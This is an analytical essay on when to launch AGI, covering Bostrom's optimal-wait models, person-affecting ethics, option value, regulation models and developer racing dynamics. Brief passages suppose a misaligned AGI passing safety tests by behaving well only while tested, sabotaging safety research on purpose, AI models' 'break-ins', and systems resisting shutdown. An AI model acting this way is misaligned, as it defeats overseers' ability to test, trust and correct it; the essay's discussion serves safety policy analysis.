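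Denkenberger has the better argument if expected value is the right test and if preventing a takeover now makes lasting human control even slightly more likely. But Barnett is right that supporters of delay have to show that preventing a takeover would have this effect, and they can't do so just by pointing to the size of the future. Barnett also thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that a delay would do little to reduce the risk, so he would favour speed even if he cared somewhat more about future generations.

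In 2026, Bostrom set future generations aside for a different reason. He wrote that the person-affecting view may be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'", one of several views a sensible person should consider, though he wouldn't argue that it is correct. If ethics is complicated, he added, it helps to analyse one element at a time. Häggström finds the focus on living people "very uncharacteristic" of Bostrom, but *Astronomical Waste* already contains a section on it. There Bostrom reasons that if nobody alive will live to see humanity settle the stars, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. If they have even a 1% chance of living to see it, they have much more to gain. They then need humanity to survive, but they also need to stay alive until the technology arrives, so they must balance speed against safety.

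### Whether people care only about the living

Habryka thinks the person-affecting view is a terrible basis for public decisions. In his comments on the paper, he compares the view to the outlook of someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid death. He argues that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct by now. Another commenter found the comparison unfair because many altruistic people hold person-affecting views. They think helping others means helping those who exist, and that making more happy people while others suffer isn't obviously a kindness.

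Habryka also thinks the view misdescribes what living people want. He is confident that nearly all politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. Governments also plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on people alive now, and that the debts they leave may even make their net spending on future generations negative. He thinks "benefit currently existing citizens" is a poor description of governments, but a better one than "neutrally benefit all possible future people".

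Surveys suggest that most people are somewhere between the two views. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports what 2,507 people in Britain and the United States thought about human extinction. Respondents wanted to prevent it, but didn't find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity but allowed it to recover. Someone who took the impersonal view would consider extinction far worse, because it would prevent all future generations from existing.

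*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that between 66% and 70% of respondents in its US and Chinese samples thought extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the pain of those who died, the loss of human progress, and a duty to protect future generations. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of American respondents agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. But another group of Americans, who ranked it against seven other issues, placed it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

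A belief that extinction is unlikely does not, on its own, explain the low ranking well. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to be 30% to make prevention the top priority. In an experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some people how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the chance of human extinction that people required from 20% to 9.5%, but barely changed how they ranked preventing extinction against other issues. People seem to care about humanity's survival for reasons beyond their own lives, but far less than the impersonal view requires.

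Bostrom argues that love for one's family has roughly no net effect on the best date to launch AGI. A grandparent might accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but the grandchild might want an earlier one to save the grandparent. No opposing wish offsets concern for humanity's survival, since hardly anybody wants humanity to end. That concern can only make people more cautious, unless they think humanity needs AGI to survive.

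Even modest concern for future generations can greatly lengthen the best wait before launching AGI. A commenter reran Bostrom's simplest timing model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for people alive today is eight months. Giving up 10% extends it to 11 years, which cuts the extinction risk from about 19% to 6% and still leaves people with around 1,000 expected years. If they would give up half, the wait is at least 28 years in every case in the model. The commenter calls the method crude, and the sacrifice achieves nothing where waiting doesn't make AGI safer. But a tenth of a very long life is a modest sacrifice, and anyone willing to make it should reject most of the early launch dates that are optimal in the original model.

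### Conflicts among people alive today

On the person-affecting view, the best launch date still differs among people alive now. Suppose ten more years of work would cut the risk of extinction from 30% to 5%. Waiting would raise a 30-year-old's chance of reaching a world with aligned AGI from 70% to 93%, assuming a 98% chance of surviving those years. It would lower an 85-year-old's chance from 70% to 28.5%, assuming a 30% chance of surviving them. The sick and the poor, who also have less to lose, may prefer an earlier launch too.

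Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, should shorten the wait. In the example above, if there are three 30-year-olds for every 85-year-old, waiting is better overall, because three gains of 23 percentage points add up to 69, which outweighs one loss of 41.5. If the 85-year-old's interests count double, the loss becomes 83 points and launching now is better.

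This assumes that the old are worse off. Someone could object that they are better off, having already enjoyed more life. Bostrom answers with a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, when there is only one dose of the treatment. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because they have lived fewer years so far. Since both would otherwise die at 30, their claims seem about equal.

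Poor countries complicate the argument because their populations are younger, and young people have more reason to wait. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries still have fewer years left to live on average, though their younger age narrows the gap with rich countries. Whether they would benefit from an early launch also depends on whether the new treatments reach them.

The objection Bostrom takes most seriously is the "full cup" view, on which a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years. Dying before then is bad, but living much longer adds little. This shrinks the payoff from AGI, which consists mostly of extra centuries of life, although a better quality of life still counts. Old people therefore have little to lose by missing AGI. The young become the unfortunate ones, because a failed launch could kill them before they have had their seventy years. Bostrom accepts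 that this view would make it best to wait significantly longer before launching AGI.

He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with what usually comes with it. Extra years may seem unappealing because people expect to be ill, lonely and dependent, but AGI might restore their health and keep their friends alive too. He notes that even now, many old people want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence against the idea that people have had enough life by seventy, but it doesn't show that they would value a ninth century as much as a ninth decade, which Bostrom's simplest model assumes.

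### Being unsure which view is right

If a person finds both views plausible and averages them, weighting each by the probability that it is correct, the impersonal view determines the result almost regardless of the weights. Based on the table at the start of this section, waiting 40 years instead of launching now means that each of eight billion people loses 581 years of life, or about five trillion years in total. Waiting also adds almost 20 percentage points to the chance of a future in which 10²³ people live at any one time for a billion years, or about 2 × 10³¹ expected years of life. The average therefore favours waiting as long as the impersonal view has a probability of more than about one in four billion billion.

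This happens because the average measures both views in years of life, and vastly more years count on the impersonal view. People who hold the person-affecting view would reject this common scale, because they think nobody loses anything if future lives never begin, however many there would have been.

One alternative is to give the views equal influence by rescaling their scores, so that on each view the best available option scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

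| Launch | Person-affecting score | Impersonal score | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| In 11 years | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| In 40 years | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The 11-year wait is now the best option for anyone who gives the person-affecting view a probability between about 27% and 78%. It is a good compromise because it reduces living people's life expectancy by only a tenth and provides most of the extra safety.

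The scores depend on which options are on the list. Suppose we add the option of never building AGI, which gives living people 40 years and, we assume, forfeits the long future. This option is the worst on both views, so adding it changes all the other scores. Someone who is 70% confident in the person-affecting view would previously have chosen to wait 11 years. They should now launch immediately, even though they never considered the new option worth choosing.

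Another approach is Bostrom's moral parliament, in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its plausibility and the delegates bargain over what to do. They don't need a common scale to find a deal that both sides prefer to a deadlock, but the deal depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the companies would launch anyway, delegates for people alive today have little reason to accept an 11-year wait. If a ban would stay in place until the parliament agreed to lift it, those same delegates would have to offer a lot of safety to get any launch at all.

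## Waiting for a safer system

The launch dates in the last section were only examples. The best date depends on how quickly waiting makes AGI safer and on how much is lost with each year of delay. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk it removes, multiplied by what is at stake, exceeds the loss from that year's delay.

Avoiding a misaligned outcome means getting an aligned one instead, so the gain is the payoff plus the severity. With a payoff of 10 and a severity of 100, the gain is 110. If the risk is 20% and another year of safety work would cut it to 18%, the year is worth 0.02 × 110, or 2.2. If the delay loses 0.5 in value, people should wait. Once the risk is down to 2%, the same proportional improvement removes only 0.2 percentage points and is worth 0.22, so they should launch. If waiting doesn't reduce the risk, severity may be a reason never to launch, but it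 isn't a reason to launch later.

### Bostrom's optimal wait

Bostrom applies this rule to people alive today and measures everything in years of life. His formula has four inputs:

- p₀, the initial risk, is the chance that AGI would kill everyone if somebody launched it today.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that risk. Safety progress of 10% a year means that r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.
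- m₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI. He uses 1/40, or 2.5%, which gives people 40 more years on average.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. He uses 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.

After t years of waiting, the risk p has fallen to p₀e^(−rt). Someone alive at that point gains two things from another year's wait. They live through the year itself, and the risk falls by about r × p, which is worth r × p × 1/m₁ years of life. Against this, they have a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which would have given them (1 − p)/m₁ years on average. The gain and the cost are equal when

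1 + rp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁.

Solving for p gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The best wait, t*, is the time that the initial risk takes to fall to this level:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the initial risk is below p*, the formula gives a negative waiting time and people should launch at once. With safety progress of 10% a year, p* is 18.6%. An initial risk of 20% takes about 8 months to fall to that level, and a risk of 50% takes about 9.4 years. If safety never improves, p* is 97%, the same limit as in the choice between now and never.

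| Yearly safety progress | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95% risk and 1% progress, Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

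Slow progress and very fast progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by 1% a year, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, while if it falls by 90% a year, a short wait removes most of the danger. Long waits are best when the initial risk is high and progress is somewhere in between, or when the risk is extreme and progress is slow. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 10% a year, people should still launch with almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, even after a long wait.

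### Discounting and the quality of life after AGI

These waits are based on valuing a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, m₀ + r in the formula becomes m₀ + 0.03 + r, and the waits get longer. The table shows how the waits change, at 10% safety progress, as Bostrom adds assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
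|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also, life after AGI is twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Also, each extra year adds less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years favours caution because it reduces the value of the longer lives a successful launch would bring. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch then less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life, instead of multiplying it by 35. The effect is greatest when safety improves slowly. With a 50% risk and progress of 1% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from nothing to 29 years. With a 99% risk and progress of 0.1% a year, it lengthens the wait from 58 years to 825, so nobody alive today would live to see the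 launch.

A better life after AGI shortens the wait, but once that life is good enough, making it better barely changes the best launch date. The better it is, the more people lose by dying before the launch, but they also lose more if the launch kills them. At 10% progress and a 3% discount rate, people should wait if the risk is above 34%, even if life after AGI would be infinitely good.

### When misalignment is worse than death

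Bostrom's formula treats a failed launch as no worse than death. The following extension, which isn't in his paper, allows it to be worse. Suppose that for each person alive at the launch, misalignment is as bad as dying and losing W further years of life. The difference between success and failure then grows from 1/m₁ to 1/m₁ + W years, a factor of 1 + W·m₁. Multiplying p₀ by that factor in Bostrom's formula gives the best wait.

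If W is 1,400 years, the factor is 2. Doubling p₀ adds (ln 2)/r to any wait that was already worthwhile, which is 6.6 years if safety progress is 10% a year.

| Extra harm per person (W) | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 20% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| 1,400 years | 7.3 years | 15.9 years | none |
| 14,000 years | 23.4 years | 32.1 years | 115 years |

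In the right-hand column, people should still launch immediately when misalignment carries an extra harm of 1,400 years, which makes it far worse than death. With a 20% risk and 1% progress, another year of waiting lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points. With 2,800 years at stake, that reduction adds 5.6 years of life on average, or 6.6 including the year itself. But a launch still adds 0.8 × 1,400 − 0.2 × 1,400, or 840 years on average, so a 2.5% chance of dying before it is an expected loss of 21 years.

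Severity starts to matter in this case when W reaches about 3,450 years. Above that, each doubling of the factor adds 69 years to the wait. When W is 14,000 years, the best wait is 115 years, by which time 94% of the people alive today would have died. Two people who agree that progress is slow could therefore disagree about whether to launch now or in the next century solely because they disagree about how bad misalignment would be. If progress is 50% a year, each doubling adds only one year, so that disagreement would affect the launch date much less.

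The extension counts only harm to people alive today who live to see the launch. If misalignment also harmed people born during the wait, or prevented later generations from existing, the best wait would be longer.

### Pausing once AGI exists

Bostrom doesn't expect safety to improve at a steady rate. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and have to guess which of their methods will still work. Once developers have an AGI that they could deploy but haven't, researchers can examine the real thing under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He therefore assumes a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately and a 50% risk would fall as follows:

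| Period after AGI becomes available | Yearly safety progress | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Next year | 25% | 26% |
| Next five years | 5% | 20% |
| After that | 2% | falls slowly |

With the assumptions in the bottom row of the earlier table, the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when progress slows, so its length depends largely on Bostrom's guesses about how long each period lasts. Someone who starts with a 50% risk would launch once it had fallen to 26%, because the next five years of work would lower it by only six more percentage points.

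The burst also gives people a reason to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the initial risk is 20%. If developers could instead build AGI immediately, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than if they had waited for AGI to arrive and launched without a pause. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice assumes that rushing to AGI doesn't make the first system more dangerous, and that developers will stop when they get there, which a developer with close rivals may not be able to do.

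The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate from other causes. If that rate doubled when AGI became available, perhaps because nearly-AGI systems had spread the ability to make biological weapons, the best pause for a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to about 7 months. If medicine had already lowered the death rate to its post-AGI level, the best pause for a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

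### Launching only if the tests go well

A fixed date makes sense only if nothing people learn in the meantime could change the decision. Bostrom therefore adds tests to his model. When AGI becomes available, the decision-maker thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone passes nine times out of ten.

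Before the first test, safety work has cut the average risk from 50% to 40%. The decision-maker then uses Bayes' rule to revise that estimate. Because dangerous systems pass less often than safe ones, a pass lowers it to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. A single result is weak evidence, but a system that keeps failing is almost certainly dangerous.

The best plan specifies how to respond to test results instead of fixing a launch date. In the scenario where AGI is available immediately, the decision-maker waits an average of 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety improves by 10% a year rather than 5% in the middle period, testing instead shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2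 and raises the risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. The decision-maker is still better off, because the benefit of launching two years sooner outweighs the extra risk.

These gains are modest, at most 3.6% of expected value in any scenario, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and rather insensitive tests. Better tests would be worth more. But he also assumes that a system's chance of failing a test is proportional to its danger. A misaligned AGI that recognized a test and behaved well until it was over would pass however dangerous it was, and the decision-maker would launch sooner as a result.

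### How fast safety really improves

Bostrom offers no data for any of his rates of safety progress, and he describes some of the values he tries as perhaps unrealistically extreme. Measuring the rate would require two estimates of the risk, made at different times and accurate enough to show the change between them. No such estimates exist. Forecasters' estimates can differ by more than a hundredfold, which is far too much to detect a 10% yearly improvement.

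The burst of progress is plausible, but no one has measured it either. Researchers would surely learn things from a real AGI that they can't learn from weaker systems. But they would also depend on help from a system they didn't yet trust, which might do safety research badly on purpose.

Whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on small differences in how much it reduces the yearly risk of extinction. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that extends Jones's growth model, considers a six-month pause before people start using an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. When extra consumption loses its value fairly slowly and people discount the future at the higher of the two rates considered, the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly risk to 0.9%, but not if it cuts the risk only to 0.95%. Across all the cases, however, the pause raises the value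 of the future by up to 3.3% and lowers it by only about 0.4%.

Bostrom's basic model has a similar imbalance. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and people wait 9.4 years because they expect safety progress of 10% a year. Launching immediately would have given them 700 years of life on average. Waiting gives them about 910 if they are right about progress, but about 612 if progress is only 1% a year. Because waiting gains 210 years in the first case and loses 88 in the second, it is the better choice if they think there is at least a 30% chance that progress is 10% rather than 1%. They need some reason to think safety research might succeed, but they don't need to be confident that it will.

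### Waiting for humanity's sake

Damon Binder's 2021 model applies the same reasoning to the survival of humanity. Success depends on humanity surviving until the launch and then surviving the launch itself. If h is the yearly background risk of extinction, each year of waiting lowers the chance of reaching the launch by a proportion h. It also raises the chance that the launch goes well, 1 − p, by a proportion rp/(1 − p). As Bostrom summarizes the result, the best time to launch is when these proportions are equal:

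rp/(1 − p) = h, or p* = h/(h + r).

Humanity should wait as long as another year's delay raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than it lowers humanity's chance of surviving until then. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts the risk from AGI by a tenth each year, humanity should launch when that risk has fallen to a little under 1%.

The result is Bostrom's formula with two changes. The first sets the death rate after a successful launch to zero. The second, which makes a very large difference, replaces each person's yearly risk of death with the yearly risk of human extinction.

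| Initial risk and safety progress | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, 10% progress | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% risk, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 20% risk, 1% progress | none | 79 years |

People who care mainly about humanity's survival should be willing to wait even when safety research is slow, because humanity loses so little in a typical year. A higher background risk shortens the wait. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war, and cared only about its own country, would launch AGI once the risk from AGI fell to nearly 9%. If that risk started at 20%, the government would wait about 8 years rather than 29.

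Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could make AGI safe enough for such a government to launch, but not safe enough for humanity. This would increase the danger only if, without the technique, the government would have waited until the risk was even lower.

Severity affects this model as it does Bostrom's. If misaligned AGI would be as much worse than extinction as a good future would be better than it, the factor is again 2, and the best wait at 10% progress is 6.6 years longer.

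### Keeping the option to build

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it does nothing to make AGI safer, because people might find out how dangerous it is. Economists have made this argument about developing wild land. People who wait a year can still develop a valley, but they can't restore it once they have. Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that an efficient policy in such cases generally involves some restriction of the activity.

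*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the reasoning in two periods. A planner must decide now whether to develop a piece of land, and will learn next period whether it is worth more developed or wild. Developing now fixes the outcome for both periods, while preserving the land lets the planner choose whichever use turns out to be better. A planner who ignores this and compares only the average values of developed and wild land will undervalue preservation by an amount called the option value. This amount is never negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

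To apply this to AGI, suppose the payoff is 10, severity is 100 and the risk is 8%, just below the 9% break-even risk. Waiting would reduce the payoff by 1 and leave the risk unchanged, but might show whether this AGI is aligned.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 | 1.2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 0.92 × 9 − 0.08 × 100 | 0.28 |
| Wait, learn the truth, build only if aligned | 0.92 × 9 | 8.28 |

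The knowledge is worth 8 more than building without it, which is the risk multiplied by the severity. If misalignment were ten times as bad, the knowledge would be worth ten times as much. When a delay of this kind is available, building now is right only if the risk is below about 1%, rather than 9%. A less reliable investigation is still valuable. If it caught only half of misaligned systems and never rejected an aligned one, waiting would be worth 8.28 − 4, or 4.28.

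If waiting reveals nothing and improves nothing, it only delays the benefits, even though extinction is irreversible. Anyone who wants a delay because AGI is irreversible should be able to say what people will learn in the meantime.

Caution can cause irreversible losses too. An OECD chapter on this kind of option value notes that both the costs of a policy and the benefits it protects may be impossible to recover. For AGI, the clearest example is the people who die during the delay. Arrow and Fisher's valley example has no such loss, and these deaths are why Bostrom's waits are so much shorter than Binder's.

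### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024; working paper 2023), Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, in which the new technology turns out to have very damaging uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back.

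Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is disastrous. The model's main example assumes that half of the sectors that have adopted the technology couldn't switch back after a disaster, and that they would suffer damage of between one and five times their output. The initial probability that the technology is disastrous is 20%, and if it is, the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8%. The planner should therefore start with the sectors where misuse would do least harm and expand slowly at first, then faster as the probability falls. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

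In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, they assume that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, as it would if a better language model also wrote better disinformation. Second, society can be stuck with the damage permanently, whereas a delay is temporary, so the planner should care more about avoiding permanent damage when the technology improves faster. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at one unit a year and grows forever has a present value of 71 units if it grows at 2.6% and 500 units if it grows at 3.8%. A year's delay loses only one year's extra output in either case.

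This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where a disaster would destroy less than the new technology produces, faster growth means the planner should adopt the technology sooner. But if the planner is unsure how large the damage would be, any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.

In Bostrom's model, by contrast, a better life after AGI shortens the optimal wait. The results differ because Acemoglu and Lensman assume a household that lives forever, so it loses only a year's worth of gains by waiting a year. In Bostrom's model, people who die while waiting lose all the centuries they would otherwise have had, and the better those centuries would be, the more they lose. A large payoff is therefore a good argument for hurrying if it consists of saving people who would die in the meantime, but a much weaker one if it consists of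 growth that people can enjoy a little later.

The 40 and 60 years are illustrations for a technology that might cause unemployment, cyberattacks or disinformation, not estimates for AGI. A misaligned superintelligence wouldn't leave half of the economy free to go back to the old technology, which strengthens the case for caution. Its misalignment also might not become apparent after 20 years on average. If people weren't using it, they would learn very little from 20 years without visible harm.

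### Learning by waiting and learning by using

That last point is a problem for Acemoglu and Lensman's argument, because they assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers the opposite case, in which harms come to light only through real-world use. Learning through use generally favours faster adoption, because people can discover and respond to problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if they can withdraw the technology afterwards.

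Gans's assumption is often realistic for today's AI systems. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins this way, and the harm was limited. The same method would be reckless with a superintelligence, because people might not survive the discovery. But people may not notice when a system becomes too powerful to withdraw.

One compromise is to use a system on a small scale first. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either allow immediate release or require a trial in a restricted setting. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. This resembles Bostrom's testing policy and has the same weakness, which is that a system may behave differently in a trial than it would after release.

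*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model where a company scales up a technology over time and can't scale it back down. Both scaling and waiting reveal information, and some side effects appear only after the technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. The paper proposes a speed limit, a cap on how far the company may have scaled up by each date. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and raises the limit faster or slower as evidence comes in.

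The regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows. The company may always go slower than the limit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. So if the company goes slower than the limit because of something it has learned, society should be glad. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, under these assumptions, the speed limit gives the best possible guarantee against the worst case. They also show that the reasoning still holds if waiting makes the technology safer as well as better understood.

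The proof doesn't establish how high the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. That is a fair judgement about the systems of 2023, but the safety record of weak systems is poor evidence about AGI. A limit based on that record could safely rise while systems remained weak, but would need to fall before they became strong enough to resist being switched off.

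## When one developer's caution does not lower the risk

The optimal waiting times in the last section apply to a single decision-maker who can hold AGI back until it is safer. No company is in that position. If one developer waits, another may launch first, and everyone then faces the rival's risk. The severity of the consequences determines how much each percentage-point reduction in the probability of misalignment is worth, but a developer can't infer from it whether slowing down will lower that probability or raise it.

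### A delay that raises the risk

In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley argues that stopping alone is a bad bet for a careful company if a rival carries on. In his example, the company thinks AGI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if the rival does. By that estimate, stopping would double the risk from 20% to 40%.

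But the rival might slow down too. Suppose the careful company would then still finish first, and the extra safety work would cut the risk to 10%. If the rival has a 10% chance of slowing, a delay leaves an average risk of 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 40%, or 37%. The table shows what the delay is worth with a payoff of 10.

| Chance that the rival slows | Risk without a delay | Risk with a delay | Value of delaying (severity 100) | Value of delaying (severity 1,000) |
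|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 37% | −18.7 | −171.7 |
| 90% | 20% | 13% | +7.7 | +70.7 |

Making the disaster ten times worse makes the case for speed about nine times stronger in the top row, and the case for delay about nine times stronger in the bottom row. The company should delay if the rival has more than a two-in-three chance of slowing, however bad the disaster would be. Severity affects that threshold only if the delay also loses some of AGI's benefits, and then only slightly. If the loss is 0.5, the threshold is 68% with a severity of 100 and 67% with a severity of 1,000.

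The 40% is the weakest number in this argument because it is the company's own opinion of its competitor. Another commenter expects that Anthropic's Dario Amodei would put the risk at possibly under 1% if his own company reached superintelligence first. If each company believes it is the careful one, they will all hurry, and most will be wrong about being careful. If the rival's risk is actually 20% too, losing the race adds no danger, and any chance that the rival will slow down makes the delay worthwhile.

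### How racing makes developers careless

Dearnaley takes the rival's carelessness as given. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model how competition could produce it. Several teams race to build the first AGI:

- Each team has an ability drawn at random from between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.
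- The winner's AGI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster that is equally bad for every team.
- A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains d × s × e/μ. But it was going to win one time in n anyway, and in those cases the AGI is now less safe, which loses d/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

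s = μ/(ne).

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With μ at 1, the formula gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that more information can raise the risk. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows its own ability, and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to keep up. When everyone's ability is public, the leader can take only the precautions its lead allows, which are few in a close race. Knowing the other team's ability doesn't always add to the risk, though. With μ at 1 and enmity of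 0.5, the risk rises from zero to 56% when each team learns its own ability, then falls to 42% when each also learns the other's.

Severity enters this model through enmity, which depends on how bad a rival's win would be compared with a disaster:

e = (own win − rival's win) / (own win − disaster).

Suppose a team values its own win at 10, a rival's win at −80 and a disaster at −100. Enmity is then 90/110, or 0.82, and with five such teams and μ at 1, the risk of disaster is 76%. If the teams value a disaster at −1,000 instead, enmity falls to 0.09 and every team chooses complete safety. Greater severity makes these teams more careful, but it gave Dearnaley's company a reason to hurry because that company expects its rival to be more dangerous than itself. These teams all choose the same safety level.

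A developer that thinks a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction will accept nearly any risk to prevent it. Many people in the industry fear a rival's victory, including Amodei, who writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Even if he is right about how bad that would be, this fear makes the race more dangerous.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.) Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies' models are rarely more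 than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also explains why a company that fears AI would build it. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that safer practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. When a particular practice attracted new recruits, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

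Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Besides his worry about authoritarian states, he cites AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely. He admits that the Race to the Top works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor trade. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in getting others to copy them if they also copy its speed. He adds that a company can set an example from second place.

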